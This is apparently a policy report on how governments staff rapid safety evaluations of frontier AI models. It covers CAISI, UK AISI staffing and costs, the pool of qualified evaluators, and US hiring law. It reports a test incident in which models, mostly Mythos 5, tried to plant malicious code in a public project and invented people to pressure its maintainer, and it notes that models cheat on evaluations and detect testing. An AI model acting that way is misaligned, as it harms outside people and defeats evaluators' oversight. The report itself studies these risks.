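In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, protested in a letter to the White House (Budd (2026)). He argued that developers and outside researchers learn from published results, and that CAISI's reports had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models. There are reasons to keep a detailed account of a model's hacking skills secret, but the halt also prevents outsiders from checking Kessler's statement, or Anthropic's, against CAISI's findings.

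### The executive order and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable's release. According to Budd's letter, the order has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly develop the classified hacking test and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". It also has the NSA's director decide when the government may share assessments with developers and researchers, and sets up a clearinghouse where agencies deal with software vulnerabilities. The Treasury is an odd choice for such technical work. Its role probably stems from the response to Mythos, which Bessent led largely because of the danger to banks.

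None of these three agencies belongs to the Commerce Department, and Budd asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together. This would make sense because it would combine the NSA's knowledge of hacking with CAISI's knowledge of how to test models. Access is a problem even for the NSA. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) links to a June report that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5. They lost it because of a separate dispute, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some military uses of its models.

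Officials finished the order's testing framework only in August, too late for the Fable episode. The order still affects what companies will do next time. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the order's process.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. It is not clear that the force has its own technical staff. The reported plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House might give the president's staff some expertise, but it would shrink an already small team.

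### Which failures more evaluators would have prevented

A larger CAISI staff would have helped most in the second half of June, when the government was retesting Fable's safeguards while also deciding about GPT-5.6. One team could have attacked the new classifier while another worked on OpenAI's model. More people might also have found more vulnerabilities before launch. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's two models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's larger staff may explain the difference, but it could also reflect what each body tells developers or lets them publish.

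The US government did not compare Fable with GPT-5.5 on Friday 12 June, but it probably had enough staff to do so. By that evening Anthropic had checked that GPT-5.5 could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Three or four CAISI evaluators with the report could have attempted the same check in an afternoon. They, like any reserve of outside experts, would have needed someone to send them the report and wait for their answer.

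More evaluators could not have told officials how much risk to accept. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say that no current model has them. Without an agreed scale, one side could call the jailbreak minor and the other could call it a threat to national security, and both could accept the same test results. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

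- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

Evaluators can measure the first of these, the comparison with other models. Governments still have to decide what score justifies a recall, and they should do so before the next alarm.

The export control was a separate problem. Anthropic could obey it only by shutting down worldwide, which left little room for a proportionate response, whatever the evaluators found. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The distrust between Anthropic and the security agencies also had causes that testing Fable could not remove.

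Officials heard from Jassy before they heard from Fall, and this is the hardest failure to fix by hiring. Jassy reached the Treasury Secretary within hours of raising his concern. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic came on Monday, three days after the order. Nobody in government had a legal duty to listen to him before then, and fifty more evaluators on his staff would not have changed that.

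## The UK AI Security Institute: a large permanent team as the alternative to a surge

British evaluators can more easily make themselves heard in government, because Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Britain should also need a surge less often, because it permanently employs far more evaluators than the United States. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that the pace of AI development surprised even them, he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

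### Staff, budget and recruitment

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. It also has policy, strategy and operations teams, so the New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only the technical staff. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If that were spread over three years, it would raise the yearly budget by about 60 percent.

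Transformer reported in July that the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. At the New York Times' exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, the institute's £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million that Transformer counts for CAISI. Without the loan, the ratio is 8.8. The staffing claim is harder to confirm because Transformer gives no headcount. If the institute has 100 evaluators, CAISI would have at most 33, which is consistent with the 28 that its appropriation would pay for at IFP's rate.

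The institute's staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". They come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Some are from outside Britain, including the 25-year-old American who leads the red team, which attacks models' safeguards. The institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a notice on a public job board, invited applications until 30 August. Open advertising attracts people officials would never have thought of, but it is too slow to enlarge the team during an emergency.

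### The April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on 7 April 2026. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it, and published its findings six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve something hidden there. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 percent of the time. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks. A range called The Last Ones requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

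Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the evaluators said they could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial controls.

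The six days measure how soon outsiders could read a government's assessment, not how long the work took. Neither account reports when the institute received the model, how many people tested it, or when ministers heard the results. The institute regularly tests models before release, so it probably had this one before 7 April, and ministers may have had a first answer before the public knew the model existed. The New York Times reports that the red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is a direct measurement of speed, but like GAO's exercise, the test covered refusals and not full ability.

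The April findings, including the failure on Cooling Tower, were out of date within about a month. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

### The July incident

In July the institute investigated an accident in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), evaluators were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. They did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To bring out the models' full ability, the evaluators gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers.

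In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. The evaluators began reviewing the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Over the following week, staff searched all 122 runs with software and by hand, and worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the models had left behind. The institute told the public on Tuesday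 4 August, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

The incident report omits how many people did this work, when ministers learned of it, and when the institute first had access to the two models. The institute must have started working with Anthropic's new models by early June, since Anthropic credits it with attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

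The problem went unnoticed for up to three days because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. Containing it then took an hour. The institute admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some of the instructions were also wrong, which led the model to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. An experienced team made these mistakes in a routine week, and newcomers working in a hurry on unfamiliar systems would probably make more. This is a reason to have permanent staff run the most dangerous tests, even when outsiders design them.

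### What made the speed possible

The April assessment was fast mainly because the tests already existed. The institute has built progressively harder hacking tests since 2023 and had run earlier models through them, so when Mythos Preview arrived, the evaluators could compare it with Opus 4.6 on the same range. They also had enough computing power to allow up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at The Last Ones, or a billion for ten attempts.

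This stock of tests needs constant replacement. By May, Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, and the institute was already building harder ones with active defenders, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. New tests have to be built between emergencies, so people who come in only for emergencies cannot do this work.

The evaluators also did not have to negotiate access from scratch. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". The companies also benefit, because the red team reports weaknesses that they can then repair. Trust matters especially when evaluators need classifiers switched off, which a developer would be unwise to do for strangers.

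The institute also had connections inside government. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, advises British organisations on protecting their computers. In its April findings, the institute referred readers to the NCSC for practical advice, and the two bodies had recently published joint guidance for defenders. A warning could therefore reach hospitals and power companies through an organisation they already dealt with.

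### Access, pay and simultaneous emergencies

UK AISI has no regulatory power and can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". These accounts may conflict because some companies disclose more than others, but either way the companies could stop cooperating.

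The US government can also block the institute's access to models. The June order against Anthropic applied to all foreign nationals, so its terms also shut out the institute's British staff. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration later blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says only that the new evaluations followed work with developers and the US government, which is consistent with Muncaster's account but doesn't confirm it. If a capability jump had come during the block, Britain's more than 100 evaluators would have had no access to the newest models.

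New British legislation would help only after something had gone wrong. In *Cyber security*, Miller of the firm HelmGuard describes a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government gather information when an incident follows from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). Miller thinks the clause is too weak because companies would not have to report near misses. It apparently would also not cover a model that alarmed its developer in testing but caused no incident.

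Pay is a slower problem. The institute's maximum salary is about $195,000, so it depends on people who will accept a large pay cut for a few years. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Some turnover is useful because new arrivals bring recent experience from the companies. Former staff would also make excellent emergency recruits if the government kept their security clearances current. But even a team of 100 can lack the person it most needs if its best elicitation engineer leaves shortly before a capability jump.

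The team would probably struggle with several jumps at once. The institute lists seven research areas, including cyber misuse, safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. If its technical staff were evenly divided, each area would have about 14 people. The team might manage a jump in hacking and another in autonomy together, but two in hacking would require the same few specialists. In July, the institute stopped all related evaluations and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models while it dealt with the accident. If a developer had reported an alarming new model then, the people best able to test it would have been busy reading old transcripts. The government's 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could take over such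 investigations from the institute, although it may have to recruit from the same small group of people.

### The yearly cost of permanent and on-call evaluators

Britain's figures provide a test of the Institute for Law & AI's argument that a large permanent team costs too much. If 100 technical staff each earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22 percent of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover expenses such as support staff, employer costs and research. A government that relied on outsiders would still have many of these expenses.

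There seems to be no published price for keeping AI evaluators on call, so that side of the comparison is an estimate. IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, including overheads, comes to about £262,500, or roughly £1,200 for each of 220 working days. This is an American figure, probably too high for Britain. The table assumes that people on call train for 10 days a year and that an emergency occupies them for 20 working days. It excludes the costs of computing power and building tests.

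| Arrangement | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 permanent evaluators | 100 × £262,500 | £26.3 million |
| 100 on call, no emergency | 100 × 10 days × £1,200 | £1.2 million |
| 100 on call, one emergency | 100 × 30 days × £1,200 | £3.6 million |
| 100 on call, one emergency, at five times the daily rate | 100 × 30 days × £6,000 | £18 million |
| 30 permanent and 70 on call, one emergency | (30 × £262,500) + (70 × 30 days × £1,200) | £10.4 million |

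In a year with one emergency, on-call evaluators would cost about a seventh as much as permanent staff, but that depends heavily on their daily rate. At £6,000 a day, which is closer to what AI companies pay their best engineers, an on-call evaluator costs more than a permanent one after 44 days of work in a year.

It also depends on how often the government calls them. In 2026 it might have called them for Mythos Preview in April, Fable in June, the July incident and the new models in October. Four emergencies would mean 90 days of work per person, including training. The total would be £10.8 million at the lower rate and £54 million at the higher one. Few employers would release their best people for that long.

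The mixed arrangement in the last row would save about £16 million, roughly a quarter of the institute's present budget, compared with employing 100 permanent evaluators. But the government would lose the work of 70 people in ordinary weeks, when the institute builds its ranges and tests older models on them. Saving money is therefore a fairly weak reason to rely on a surge for a country prepared to spend as much as Britain does. A better reason is that a surge can bring in specialists the permanent team lacks, since even a team of 100 will be missing some expertise that an emergency requires.

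## How many people are qualified and could be called

Governments can call in the specialists their permanent teams lack only if enough of them work elsewhere and could start within days. Nobody seems to have counted them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, even the US government has no complete database of AI security experts who hold a security clearance (official permission to see classified information), and its agencies often cannot tell what technical staff other agencies have. The available figures are headcounts of whole organisations, which include many people who don't test models for dangerous abilities.

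### What "qualified" means

An assessment needs people with three different kinds of skill, and the supply of each is different.

- An elicitation lead can direct the attempt to bring out a dangerous ability in one of the most advanced models, and can tell a weak model from a weak attempt.
- A test engineer can install existing tests, run them on many machines and work out why they break.
- A domain judge knows biology, chemistry, hacking or another field well enough to decide whether the model's output would work in practice, and needs to know little about AI.

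Domain judges are the easiest to find, since many already work for governments. Elicitation leads are probably the scarcest, because they can only learn the work on recent models. One person interviewed by the Institute for Law & AI said that US cyber agencies, though otherwise strong, have an acute shortage of staff who can manage projects involving both AI and hacking. The same person saw specialists in AI and biology leaving the government.

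The institute's November 2025 report, written with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, divides AI security experts into eight categories.

| Category | What these people do |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand and control AI systems |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test abilities, attack safeguards and trace harmful behaviour to its cause |
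| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several models interact, including collusion |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Track computing use, and roll back or shut down a running system |
| Adversarial defence | Protect model weights and remove hidden triggers |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Defend AI products against jailbreaks and other misuse |
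| Data integrity and forensics | Find contaminated training data and trace where it came from |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against official standards |

An appendix to the report has nine rows because it separately lists security engineering (protecting data centres, stored weights and the software development process). An agency using the typology to take stock of its staff should probably use this longer version.

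The typology was designed for whole crises, including containment, so much of it has little to do with a rapid assessment. Elicitation leads and test engineers belong in the second category. Domain judges fall outside the typology because the report leaves biosecurity and chemical expertise to other teams. The typology also records what kind of work people do, not how well they do it. Someone who once ran a standard benchmark would be in the same category as someone who has spent three years getting models to do things their developers thought impossible. An inventory would be more useful if it also recorded which models each person had tested, and when.

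### Headcounts and their dates

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites a September 2025 count of about 600 full-time technical AI safety staff in 68 organisations worldwide, plus roughly 500 people in governance and policy. The count's compiler visited organisations' websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. Only three of the organisations, with 100 technical staff in total, had evaluation as their main activity: UK AISI (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19).

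The count is too low for the wider field because it covers only organisations that present themselves as AI safety groups. A researcher at one university centre replied that it had about 18 technical people, not the 10 listed. EA Crux Project cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that several thousand people work on major AI risks once company and university researchers are included. But most of those extra people are not evaluators either. Depending on the definition, the pool is 100, 600 or several thousand, and a minister told only the largest figure would greatly overestimate how many evaluators are available.

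The narrowest group grows slowly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, for example, had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* By October it still had fewer than 50, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In late November METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff.

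Money does not explain the slow growth. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, against contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It offers researchers between $250,000 and $450,000 a year in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a job advertisement, which is well above the top salary at UK AISI. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has nevertheless had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

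Apollo Research specialises in detecting whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes staff who design and run evaluations, others who do basic research on the same problem, and a team that builds monitoring software for coding agents. The number of people Apollo could send to test a new model is therefore smaller than its total headcount.

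The largest group of qualified people works at AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI says that frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment (making models behave as intended), safety and security. Companies are reluctant to give details, partly because the figures could reveal their commercial priorities. The only evidence on the national laboratories is an interviewee's remark that they have more expertise than people realise and are less short of staff than other agencies. University researchers work in many small groups, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers move on every few years.

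| Employer | People | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | Mid-2026 | Its own figure |
| CAISI | Slightly over 20 | November 2025 | Institute for Law & AI |
| METR | 25 technical staff, fewer than 50 in total | October and November 2026 | Its staff page and CNBC |
| Apollo Research | 19 | September 2025 | Estimate from its website |
| Vals AI, which builds tests of professional tasks | About 30 | October 2026 | Its chief executive, to CNBC |
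| Frontier companies' safety and security researchers | Hundreds | November 2025 | Interviews and public information |
| National laboratories | No reliable figure | | |
| Universities | No reliable figure | | |

The rows in this table can't be meaningfully added together, because some count only technical staff, others count everyone, and their dates are up to 14 months apart. Figures this old can also mislead badly because people in this field change jobs so often. For example, the US Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and a number of them had left by the time the Institute for Law & AI wrote its report.

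### From 600 people to the third day

Suppose the US government needs outside evaluators at work on a classified assessment by the third day. The calculation below starts from the 600 technical staff in the 2025 count. All its percentages are invented to illustrate the method.

| Filter | Illustrative share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety staff worldwide | | 600 |
| Can lead elicitation or run tests | 50% | 300 |
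| US citizen | 50% | 150 |
| Already holds a clearance | 20% | 30 |
| No disqualifying conflict of interest | 50% | 15 |
| Employer consents | 60% | 9 |
| Willing, and free by day three | 60% | 5 |

Evidence supports each filter, though nobody has measured what share of people each one excludes. Most people in the United States with doctorates in AI are foreign-born, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Some of them have become citizens, so the rules must exclude a smaller share than that. Independent evaluators also recruit abroad. METR (2026) tells applicants for an engineering job that it can probably sponsor a visa. A new clearance usually takes months, so only existing clearances would count on day three.

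A conflict of interest is a financial or professional stake that could bias an expert's work or make it look biased. Company employees usually own shares or options in their employer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former staff usually cannot sell theirs for some time. An evaluator who has left a company for a nonprofit may therefore still have a large stake in the company whose model is being tested.

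Employers are least likely to lend people during an AI crisis, when the government most wants them, because the crisis will probably disrupt the employers' own work. Researchers' willingness to join also depends partly on who asks. Several at frontier companies told the Institute for Law & AI that they, and probably their colleagues, would be less inclined to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security. They cited its bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work.

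Multiplying the shares is the weak point of this calculation, because it assumes that a cleared person is no more likely than anyone else to be free of conflicts or to have a cooperative employer. These qualities tend to occur in the same people. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, and the national laboratories, employ many cleared citizens, work mainly for the government and give their staff no stock in AI companies.

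The next table divides the 150 citizens into two groups. The numbers are again invented, but the shares in the right-hand column are the same as before, such as 20 percent holding a clearance and 50 percent having no conflict.

| | 30 people at laboratories and federally funded centres | 120 people at companies, nonprofits and universities | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a clearance | 25 | 5 | 30 |
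| No disqualifying conflict | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Employer consents | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Willing and free | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Pass all four filters | 18 | 0.5 | 18.5 |

The last row comes from multiplying the shares within each group separately. This gives 18 or 19 people instead of five, even though the overall shares are the same.

Correlation between skill and employer can also leave the government without a skill it needs. Suppose that 60 of the 300 people who could do the work, or one in five, are elicitation leads. If they were as available as everyone else, three or four would be among the 18. But if nearly all of them work for AI companies and independent evaluators, there may be none, and the team could run every existing test but not tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability.

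An employer's decision can also affect many people at once. If all 25 cleared people in the first group work for the same laboratory, its refusal removes all of them. The average of 18 then means that about 20 people are available in most emergencies and none in the others. Agreements with several employers reduce the risk of ending up with nobody, even if the average stays the same.

Dropping the clearance requirement would bring the total to about 35. Roughly 12 of the 16 additional people would come from companies, nonprofits and universities, where elicitation leads are more likely to work. Governments therefore have good reason to keep as much of an assessment unclassified as possible. For instance, outsiders could elicit the model's general hacking skill while cleared staff test it against real government systems.

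A few people may be enough if they are the right ones. CNBC reports that two METR employees and a contractor put together the report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He is surely right about a full audit. A rapid assessment covers a narrower question about one model, so six people could get further with it, but they would still have to leave most abilities untested.

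### The same people on several lists

The same person can appear on a government's reserve list, on a retainer (a contract signed in advance to supply experts when called) and in an employer's own crisis plan. Adding these lists together then counts more people than exist, even though each list may be accurate.

Suppose that each of the three lists has 40 names, and that 20 people are on all three while everyone else is on only one. The lists then have 120 entries but only 80 different people. When a capability jump comes, the employer keeps the 20 it shares with the government. The government expected 40 people from its reserve and 40 from its retainer, but gets 20 from each. The 20 people it loses are probably also the best, since three organisations independently chose them.

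METR's commitments in late 2026 show how several governments could end up relying on the same evaluators. METR has six researchers at Anthropic, equivalent to about a quarter of the technical staff it lists. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for embedded evaluations with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is to supply a team of six for four months. METR also has a partnership with UK AISI and a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models for the EU. It belongs to a consortium run by NIST and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. These arrangements do not necessarily promise emergency staff, but officials in London, Brussels, Washington and Sacramento could each reasonably expect to call METR after a sudden capability jump, and they would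 all be calling in the same week.

Ordinary demand for evaluators is rising too. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California passed two laws on independent evaluators in September, and that nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluations. These measures may eventually enlarge the profession by creating steady work, but in the next year or two they will mostly occupy existing evaluators.

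The obvious remedy is to ask everyone on a list who else has a claim on them, and to agree in advance whose claim comes first. Employers would have to remove anyone they would refuse to release, which few will do voluntarily if being on the list brings them prestige. Agencies within one government also need a common list. The Institute for Law & AI warns that without shared, up-to-date information, US agencies could compete for the same few experts during a crisis. California's new laws include a registry of evaluators, which might be a useful starting point, although lawmakers created it for audits.

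### Whether able engineers could learn in time

One could reasonably object that all these figures are too pessimistic, because evaluation is a young field and clever engineers learn it quickly. The four METR researchers TIME's reporter met in 2024 were all in their twenties. UK AISI grew from zero to more than 100 technical staff in under three years, and Vals AI grew from eight people to about 30 in 2026 alone. If tens of thousands of software engineers could become useful in a week, the shortage would largely disappear.

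A good engineer who receives working software and clear instructions can probably help run existing tests within a day or two. Debugging takes more experience, because a wrong result often looks like a right one. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). According to Business Standard, METR found that one unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly obtained hidden information that could help it complete its evaluations. Someone who had seen models cheat before would read the transcripts before reporting a high score as a capability jump, but a newcomer might not.

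Elicitation is even harder to learn in a week. Apollo argues that evaluators have to observe models in order to separate patterns that recur across many systems from the quirks of one. Learning this takes months of testing a series of models, and a newcomer in an emergency has only the new one. Interpreting results is also hard to learn quickly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific test settings. Experienced evaluators at least know which conclusions have turned out to be wrong before.

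METR's trouble in hiring also counts against the objection. An employer with $71 million in new commitments and salaries of up to $450,000 should find it easy to hire if any good engineer would do. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR wants people who can invent new methods and competes for them with companies that pay several times as much, while a government in an emergency could accept less skilled people.

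The objection therefore holds for test engineers, and partly for domain judges, who already know their subject and mainly need someone to explain what the model was asked to do. It fails for elicitation leads, whose number limits how many of the others a government can use. If one lead can direct six newcomers (again, only an illustration), three leads could use 18 engineers, and any further volunteers would have nobody to check their work. Access to the model may set an even lower limit. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection to a new model, with capped usage. Extra engineers would mostly be waiting to use that connection.

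## US law on hiring outside experts quickly, with British and EU comparisons

A federal agency needs a legal basis for bringing in an outside evaluator to test a model, and ordinary federal hiring, with its formal examination of candidates, is far too slow in an emergency. Three routes avoid most of that procedure: assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, appointments of experts and consultants, and a set of exceptions called Schedule A. The Institute for Law & AI compared the three and found that they still take three to six months on average. An agency could complete most of the slow steps before an emergency, but it has to choose the right route for each person.

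### Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. For-profit companies and independent researchers with no employer cannot take part. The exclusion also covers public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which are for-profit companies with a social purpose in their charters.

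The organization lending the person must have employed them in a career position for at least 90 days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 334—Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. Guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, also excludes students in research or teaching assistantships and similar temporary jobs (OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*). A doctoral student with three years' experience attacking models' safeguards could therefore be ineligible.

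A nonprofit then needs certification. It must send the agency its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of tax status, and show that one of its main functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The Institute for Law & AI thinks METR would probably qualify. An organisation cannot apply until it has a particular person to lend, but certification is permanent and other agencies may accept it. Borrowing one METR researcher for a routine project would therefore remove this step for later loans. Research centres on a list kept by the National Science Foundation do not need certification.

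Before the assignment starts, the agency, the lending institution and the person must sign an agreement. It covers pay, supervision, leave, travel, conflicts of interest and how the person will use any new skills afterwards. OPM does not have to approve it. Lawyers on both sides could settle the terms in days, but an agency negotiating with several institutions at once might need two weeks or more. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, the agency also has to obtain equipment, provide training and decide how much of the person's pay to cover.

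Once the agreement is in place, an assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. It can also be arranged so that the evaluator works only when called. The lending organization may keep paying the whole salary, so the government can get an expensive evaluator for free. The evaluator can lead a project but cannot carry out a federal employee's performance review.

The weakness is that either side can end the assignment at any time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the side ending it should give 30 days' notice, but only "where possible", so a university or nonprofit could withdraw its evaluator on the day the agency needs them. The assignment also ends automatically if the evaluator leaves that employer. Because people in AI change jobs often, an agency would have to check its list of evaluators every few months.

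### Expert and consultant appointments

Section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code lets an agency appoint an expert from anywhere, including an AI company. Each agency needs authorisation from Congress to use it, and nearly all have it. The expert can work on call indefinitely. She can also waive her government pay and keep drawing her normal salary, which federal employees usually cannot do. Her government pay cannot exceed a base rate that was about $163,000 a year in 2025, or roughly $625 a day.

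Section 3109 also covers contracts for experts' services, but a person is either an appointed employee or a contractor, never both, according to the American Bar Association's *Section 3109 as Statutory Authority*. Contractors are subject to different rules on pay and conflicts of interest.

The restrictions on appointees' work are a bigger problem. GSA's *Appointment of Consultants to FACA*, an internal instruction from the agency that manages federal property and purchasing, lists them. An expert may not do work that regular employees do, fill in during staff shortages, supervise staff or make final decisions on policy. CAISI's regular employees test AI models, and CAISI would need outside experts because it had too few employees to do the testing. Hiring experts to help with it would apparently break the first two rules.

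CAISI's lawyers might accept a narrower job, such as judging a model's work in a branch of biology that none of the staff know. An agency whose employees do not test models could justify the appointment more easily, but nobody there could tell whether the expert had done the work well.

Officials have reason to take the restrictions seriously. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts in the 2021 budget year. The agency's inspector general audited them and recommended a written agreement with each one setting out their duties. Preparing these agreements is manageable for nine people but would be slow for 40 in a week.

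### Schedule A appointments

Schedule A lists jobs for which OPM has decided that the usual examination of candidates is impracticable. It includes chaplains and lawyers, and a few of its categories suit evaluators. The current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 213—Excepted Service*.

The quickest category is for jobs with a "critical hiring need". An agency can appoint someone for 30 days and, if the work is essential, extend the appointment once for up to 30 more. The agency does not need OPM's approval, according to OPM's *Is there a hiring authority available to immediately fill critical positions*, a page written for pandemic influenza. It also needs no formal agreement with the person's employer, and the appointee may do the same work as regular staff.

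The Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency could conceivably use this category within days or a couple of weeks, but it bases that estimate on the rule having few steps rather than on measured hiring times. Guidance from the Partnership for Public Service suggests that Schedule A hiring in general takes about as long as an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment. Each person can work at most 60 days in any 12 months under this category. A four-week emergency would use almost half of that, so the same evaluator could help with two such emergencies in that period.

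Under a separate category, agencies can hire university faculty with special qualifications for up to 130 working days a year. The agency appoints the professor directly and does not need an agreement with the university, though the professor would still be wise to ask for leave. Researchers at nonprofits do not qualify.

The third useful category is for scientific and technical experts hired temporarily or occasionally "for consultation purposes". It resembles a section 3109 appointment, but without the ban on doing regular employees' work. An agency can keep an expert on call this way for years, provided they work less than 1,040 hours (130 eight-hour days) a year. The limit excludes up to 120 days of training after the first appointment and two weeks a year after that. This would suit evaluators who need to practise on the government's systems before an emergency.

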